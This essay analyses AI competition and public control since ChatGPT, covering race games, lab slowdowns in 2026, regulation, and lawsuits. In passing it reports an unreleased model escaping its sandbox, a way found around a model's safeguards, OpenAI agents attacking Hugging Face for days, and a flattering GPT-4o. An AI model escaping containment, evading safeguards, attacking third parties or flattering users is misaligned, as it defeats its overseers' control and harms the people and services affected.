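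These accounts suggest that ChatGPT brought the race forward by at least three months and perhaps by as much as a year. Both executives had reasons to give low estimates, since OpenAI looks less to blame and Google looks less beaten if the race was inevitable. Google had also been keeping chatbots from the public for about two years, so a further delay of a few months could easily have grown longer. But it is hard to imagine that nobody would have released a popular chatbot before, say, 2025.

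A later start might not have been gentler either. Without ChatGPT, many people's first conversation with a capable AI would have been with GPT-4, a bigger surprise of the kind gradual release is supposed to prevent. Google became willing to take more risk in response to a rival's popularity, and GPT-4 might have provoked the same response.

ChatGPT's release alerted rthe company's rivals and legislators a few months earlier than they would otherwise have been, but this helped the rivals more because they could act faster. Google announced a competing product in 68 days, while the European Commission had to wait 44 months before it could fine a company under the new rules for general-purpose models.

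There is good evidence that ChatGPT accelerated a race to sell chatbots and made at least one large company less cautious, but the evidence that it started the longer race towards AGI is poor. It probably intensified that race by attracting money and giving Google a reason to combine its laboratories, though nobody can say by how much.

### Two labs and a release

A simple game shows why companies may race even when they would all prefer not to. Two labs, A and B, each have a system ready and must decide whether to wait or release. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting everything it cares about, including money, reputation and safety. A's number comes first.

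| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because A gains by releasing even if it is certain that B will wait.

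Now suppose a lab that releases alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because customers or regulators punish it for going first. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2.5 by releasing, so A waits. If B releases, A still prefers to release. Each lab's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, so both will wait if each is assured that the other will.

Each lab needs to be quite sure that the other will wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and releasing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A rumour can therefore start a race between labs that both wanted to wait. This may be roughly what happened in the autumn of 2022, if OpenAI's executives thought Anthropic was about to launch. Anthropic was behaving as though it were in the second game, but its restraint could not reassure a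 rival that did not know about it.

Neither table includes the public, and most people affected by a release have no move in the game. They can influence the result only by changing the numbers in the tables, through their purchases or through laws. In 2022 their purchases and attention rewarded the lab that released first.

### Racing to the precipice

In the game, safety is part of a single score. *Racing to the precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013, models safety separately. In their model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

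The model also includes enmity, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's term for how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose some safety and stay ahead, but if it chooses too much, the other team can choose less and overtake it. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Reducing the enmity to 0.5 cuts the chance to 60%. With the enmity still at 1, increasing the lead to 0.6 cuts it to 40%.

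The paper mainly found that more teams and more enmity between them can each make a disaster more likely, particularly when cutting safety helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, it also found that risk rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead, whereas one that doesn't know its position may be giving up safety for nothing. This is a problem for iterative deployment, because releasing a product reveals a lot to rivals about the developer's capabilities.

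But the model leaves out the main benefit that OpenAI expects from release, because each team builds one AI and learns nothing from earlier ones about how to make it safe. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, no government intervenes, and nobody can correct a mistake. In the chatbot market of 2023, by contrast, several companies launched products and none won outright. The model is closer to the sudden arrival of AGI that OpenAI says it no longer expects. It becomes more relevant if a small lead could soon become decisive, for example because an AI begins to build better versions of itself. The heads of the leading labs began to voice this worry publicly in 2026.

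### Safeguards that depend on a rival

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its preparedness framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw this as a "race to the bottom" speeding up. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

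The clause is narrower than that. OpenAI wrote that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that any adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy had a similar exception in a footnote. A reasonable argument for both is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, a careful lab that withholds its own version may lose customers without protecting anyone.

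That argument works less well when a second system adds to the danger, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. It also relies on OpenAI to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, when it has a commercial reason to find that they aren't. And another company could give OpenAI grounds to be less careful, whatever the public had told it about how careful to be. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the framework for a different reduction in testing, but was glad that the company had published an update. Because the update was public, outsiders could at least see the exception before OpenAI used it.

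### The labs slow down, a little

In July 2026 employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people building AI increasingly agreed that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

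Soon afterwards, OpenAI slowed its training alone. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training and tests. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training. OpenAI itself says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as writing that this came "at a real competitive cost".

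Anthropic followed on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, by moving the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial". A six-week delay would be minor in most industries, but Google had just released four models in seven weeks.

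Anthropic's new waiting period is a better guide to the effect of competition. Amodei wants a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days by itself (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), so the proposed legal period is about four to six times as long. Some of the difference may be caution about an untested rule, since Amodei said the period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026), but it is hard to explain all of it without competition from other labs.

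The same day, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Under the plan, by Altman and Brockman, labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind. They also defended competition, which OpenAI credited with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

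Their essay left the hardest parts open: what the first limit should be, who would enforce it, and what penalty a lab would face for breaking the rules. It said society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This goes further than asking the public how a chatbot should answer questions, because it concerns what labs may build. But without a way to make that decision, labs would be waiting for an instruction that nobody has the authority to give. Landymore responded sarcastically to Altman's worries, implying that Altman could do something about them himself.

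### Whether one lab could follow the public

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and list competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

The events of 2026 show that these obstacles are not absolute. OpenAI survived its pause. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement, although rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption may have affected the price. Amodei writes that his company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In the two-lab game, a lab that waits while its rival releases gets a payoff of 1. For short delays, at least, the real payoff may be higher,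 and a lab that says it has no choice is probably exaggerating.

The larger difficulty is that one lab's restraint might not give people what they want, since the poll asked about the pace of AI as a whole. If Anthropic stopped for a year, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and the industry might hardly slow. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic itself argued in a 2026 report that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

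That amounts to saying the labs are in the second game, where assurance is enough. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios suggests, verification will not be enough, because each lab will still gain by going ahead while the others wait. They would also need penalties large enough to make going ahead unprofitable. Labs can't easily penalize one another, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Governments can impose both the penalties and the restrictions. They could also make a pause last longer than any lab would choose, which is one reason for companies to prefer a voluntary pause.

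In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this round of proposals, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that this works better for the leading company, which gives him a further reason to stay in front, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example induces others to join both the race towards superintelligence and the race towards better safety. Since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence. It tried something like this in 2022 and lost the chatbot market to OpenAI, which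 may be why it is reluctant to try again.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A lab can reasonably worry about this, but that does not entitle it to choose the pace for everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader can gain from a rule that keeps competitors from catching up. Karpf doesn't think any particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Competition limits what a lab can achieve by listening to the public on its own, but a lab can still support laws that would bind both itself and its rivals.

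## Whether the public can still refuse after release

People who never agreed to AI can still refuse it later, unless earlier releases have removed that option. Foreclosure is the loss, through earlier steps, of options the public could otherwise have chosen. A town that sells its only park to a housebuilder can't vote a year later to keep the park. Similarly, a law that binds every lab will come too late if the labs' earlier releases have already settled what it was meant to decide. Foreclosure is usually only partial, so the option still exists but becomes harder to choose each year until hardly anyone proposes it.

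### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, firms and households have adapted to it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Collingridge recalled that an early royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

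Iterative deployment looks like a way out of the Collingridge dilemma. If developers release weak systems early, people learn about the effects while change is still easy. In 2023, OpenAI hoped that people would work out what they want while the stakes were low, which is an answer to the dilemma even if OpenAI didn't have it in mind.

People learn more about a system once it is released, but releasing it does nothing to keep it under their control. Collingridge cared more about control because he doubted that anyone would ever forecast well enough. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. In later work he listed features that make correction hard, including large units, long construction times, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure.

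A chatbot does well by these standards, since OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but the data centres it runs on do badly. Iterative deployment covers models, not data centres, so the public may find it easy to change how a chatbot behaves but very hard to change the industry that makes it.

Gradual release also fails to keep refusal possible if people come to depend on a technology before its harms appear. Nobody will know for years how chatbots affect children who learned to write with them, and by then schools may have reorganised their teaching around chatbots.

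### How the options close

Four kinds of barrier can keep the public from refusing AI after its release. The barrier is technical when nobody can take a system back, and economic when firms, workers and investors depend on AI so heavily that giving it up would badly hurt them. It is political when AI companies grow strong enough to shape the rules meant to limit them, and competitive when no country is willing to stop first.

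The clearest technical case of a release that can't be undone is a model whose weights the developer has published. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open language model to allow more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published two such models that August. Earlier that year Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order covered DeepSeek's own service but could not affect copies of the company's R1 model that people had already downloaded.

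A developer can still switch off a model that runs on its own machines, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 when the US government imposed export controls on it. The controls came after Amazon reported a possible way around the model's safeguards, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. But nobody can take back the knowledge that hosted models work and that people want them, which OpenAI's rivals learned from ChatGPT.

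Economic pressure can also close off refusal, though this happens more slowly and is harder to measure. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors who pay that price are presumably counting on models that OpenAI hasn't built yet, so a government that froze AI at its present level would wipe out much of the value of their investment.

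Some customers have begun to think the same way. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* that subscribers filed a lawsuit that month accusing AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The subscribers argued that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to government rules, so their complaint was about who decides, but they also treated future progress as something they had already paid for.

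Local opposition to data centres, however, is evidence that the public can still refuse. An analysis by Data Center Watch, cited in Platformer, found that such opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and a company refused in one county can try the next. Still, people who live near a proposed site can refuse it before anyone depends on it. Societies have also given up things they did depend on, such as asbestos, though it helped that builders had other materials.

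Whether competition forecloses refusal depends on what governments believe about one another. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an AI slowdown, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Ma reports that on 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said he intended to keep the United States ahead of China. According to Austin, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, said that the country had to win the race "absolutely".

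The United States and China are in the same kind of race as the labs, but no government has authority over both countries to make them wait. Both governments refuse to slow down in general, but they do restrict particular systems, despite their officials' absolute statements. The same US administration took Anthropic's best models off the market for several weeks when it thought they were a security risk. China requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, though it is mostly worried about the content they produce.

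### Lobbying and campaign money

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, by Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), explains how dominant firms usually protect a new market. They press governments to remove rules and grant subsidies, or to write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Vertesi and colleagues think ChatGPT's release gave investors an opening to build such a market, and that people can still contest the networks of power involved while they are being assembled. The paper also lists "inevitability" among the ideas that distract critics from who is gaining power. Its argument is mostly theoretical, so it needs evidence of what companies have done.

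Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from April 2026, contrasts OpenAI's record with Altman's then-recent statement that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for frontier labs, which the governor vetoed. It also lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act, and supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for serious harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Platformer grants that lobbying is, to some extent, working within the democratic process. That seems right, and a company is entitled to argue that a bill is bad. The Illinois bill is more worrying because it would have made it harder for people to get compensation through the courts after being harmed, and the case for letting companies release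 products without permission relies on people being able to do that.

Campaign money pressures legislators before they write a bill. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI. Brockman gave as an individual. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Much of the money on each side comes from people who build AI, and a voter who wants nobody to build AGI has no comparable sponsor.

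Nobody can say how many bills this money has prevented, because legislators who avoid the subject leave no record of why. But the companies have lost some important fights. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision, popular with the industry, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Two months later, California enacted a safety law for frontier labs. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records that the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Voters had many reasons, though Ma reports that data centres had become a top issue in the campaign. On this evidence, AI companies can delay and weaken laws, but they don't control the legislatures.

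### What a way back is worth

A small calculation shows why these kinds of foreclosure matter so much to the argument for release. Suppose a developer's new system has a 0.6 probability of turning out well, worth +10 to society, and a 0.4 probability of turning out badly, worth −20. Never releasing it is worth 0.

If nobody can undo the release, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so society does better without it. If people can reverse a bad outcome, and the harm done in the meantime plus the loss from reversing it totals 2, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, even though a bad outcome is just as likely. If that total is 15, the expected value is 0.

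The developer might instead test the system without releasing it. Suppose the tests show whether the system is good or bad, but the delay reduces the gain by a tenth. A good system is then worth 9 and society never gets a bad one, so testing is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

| Choice | If the system is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with no way back | +10 | −20 | −2 |
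| Release, reversible at a loss of 15 | +10 | −15 | 0 |
| Release, reversible at a loss of 2 | +10 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Test first, then decide | +9 | 0 | 5.4 |

Release without testing beats testing only if the total loss from a bad outcome is below 1.5. OpenAI would object that tests never reveal everything, which is its main reason for releasing systems at all. The objection is sound. If the loss from reversal is 2 and tests miss more than a quarter of bad systems, releasing straight away is better. Tests may easily miss that many when the concern is effects on a whole society, though they probably miss fewer when it is a model's ability to break into computers.

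The loss from reversing a release also grows with time, as Collingridge argued. Suppose it starts at 2 and rises by 1 for every month people take to notice the harm and act. After 13 months it reaches 15, and the release no longer has any expected value. EU officials waited more than three times that long after ChatGPT's launch for the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

The example assumes that somebody knows the probabilities, and that a single score can add up gains and losses that fall on different people. It assumes that society cares only about averages, so a small chance of catastrophe gets no extra weight. It also assumes that somebody has both the power and the will to reverse a release. It treats never releasing as worth 0, which is wrong if a rival will release much the same system anyway. A high expected value wouldn't show that anyone had consented. A release worth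 5.2 on average may still impose the bad outcome on people who would have refused it.

### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, showed that a government could act against a popular chatbot within months of its release. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante said that OpenAI had told people too little about the data it collected, had no apparent legal basis for using so much personal data in training, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

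In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI gave people clearer information and a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked users to confirm their age. It restored ChatGPT on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

Italy's Garante acted under existing law. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had allowed national authorities to ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante didn't have to wait for another member state's regulator.

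Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the suspension to study how much people already relied on ChatGPT. They compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy turned to software that gets around such blocks. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, people already depended on it but could cope with the suspension, partly because some could still get access. A similar order today would affect many more businesses, because more of them have built ChatGPT into their work.

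The Garante could demand better privacy because it was responsible for regulating privacy, but it could not have kept ChatGPT out of Italy for being too capable or for threatening translators' jobs. The Italian public got a safer version of ChatGPT, but had never been asked about the product.

### Waymo on the freeways, November 2026

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has also released its product city by city, and only moved onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

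On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, after similar incidents in May, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority.

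The DMV could act within a week because Waymo needs its permission to operate. California requires separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public. The DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV also restricted the company's driverless testing permit, so Waymo can't return to the freeways by classifying its trips as tests. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers, according to its disposition letter to Waymo (CPUC, 2026).

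The order will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem, so the company, rather than the state, has the burden of proving whether its cars are safe enough to return. No American law puts a similar burden on the developer of a frontier model.

The state can also end a service altogether by taking away its permits. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost both its driverless permits. California suspended them in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Under updated rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can also temporarily bar driverless cars from an area, and a company that doesn't comply may lose its permit.

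Driverless cars are easier to refuse than chatbots. Each car is in one place at a time, the police can see it, and a state can close a road to it without closing all the others. A company can't copy a car and send it abroad in a few minutes. The permit system also existed before the cars arrived, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users before any legislature had decided who should supervise it. California's example suggests that gradual release can leave the public free to refuse, provided that an authority has the power to refuse a product before it is released.

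### The White House accord

Washington instead turned to a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies are to adopt "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

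In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) points out that under the accord, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that each company's own board would be the committee that receives the reports. Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" but didn't say what they would be. The public could not use the accord to refuse a system, and might not even learn what the auditors had found.

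Legally, though, the accord does not rule out any option. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The danger is that legislators will treat the problem as solved. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, was already saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that the brokers' regulator works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and the labs' version would have no such supervisor. The model does at least allow Congress to appoint one later.

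### The president's threat

Austin also writes that Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against the labs if they tried to slow down, but Trump's words were less definite. A clear threat would be strong evidence of foreclosure, since the government would be punishing companies for doing what most Americans tell pollsters they want. On 14 September, two days after several lab leaders had backed slower development, Trump wrote that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that a "sick conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. As reported in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, he did not say in the post that he would use that power against a lab for slowing down. He claimed that his administration had already stopped people such as Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

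In November Trump told CBS that a warning about jail had changed the behaviour of an unnamed AI executive. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) describes the story as unverified. That story was also about someone "doing something bad with AI". Together, these remarks sound more like a boast that existing law is enough than a threat against caution. The timing still makes Austin's reading understandable, and an executive who had just endorsed a slowdown might well have read the post the same way. If the post was a threat, it didn't stop Anthropic from postponing its next training run that November.

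Austin's better evidence concerns the Federal Trade Commission. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the accord and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the companies that signed it. Days later Trump appointed him to a new task force that manages the government's relations with the companies. The accord appears to approve regular meetings where the companies set safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Austin argues that this lets officials permit the cooperation they like and threaten companies over the rest.

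The restrictions on Fable 5 had the same weakness. The Commerce Department lifted them once Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, complained that outsiders didn't know what Anthropic had changed or promised, or whether other companies would have to do the same. American officials can stop an AI system after its release, but the public can't ask them to apply the same rules to another model because it can't see what those rules are.

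### Bills and lawsuits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to give the public a chance to refuse. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason argued in November that the ban would also make some of today's AI illegal. If so, the bill faces Collingridge's dilemma. In 2021 such a ban would have taken nothing away from the public, but hardly anyone would have seen the need for it. Many people see the need now, when a ban might take away something they use at work.

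Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. That ban is a more promising way to keep options open, because few people outside the labs depend on such systems yet. Democrats will have more power in that Congress, but Congress is slow, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

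Amodei's proposed legislation is less drastic. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and the government could block dangerous training. Like California's DMV, officials could refuse a system before customers came to depend on it, but only on grounds of danger. The law would therefore not let the public turn down a safe AGI that it didn't want.

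Much would depend on how hard the power was to use. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Waymo has to bear it itself. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety campaigners objected. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the company behind them. Reason had made much the same complaint in 2025.

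Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. These cases could force the company to change a released product or pay for any harm the product caused, much as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced it to change its privacy practices.

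California's suit, filed in November, is different because it concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or oversight. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The state relies on its existing laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. If it wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models. A nuisance case could therefore give a court some control over the work at a stage when the public would lose very little if it stopped, though it can't settle whether OpenAI should be building those models.
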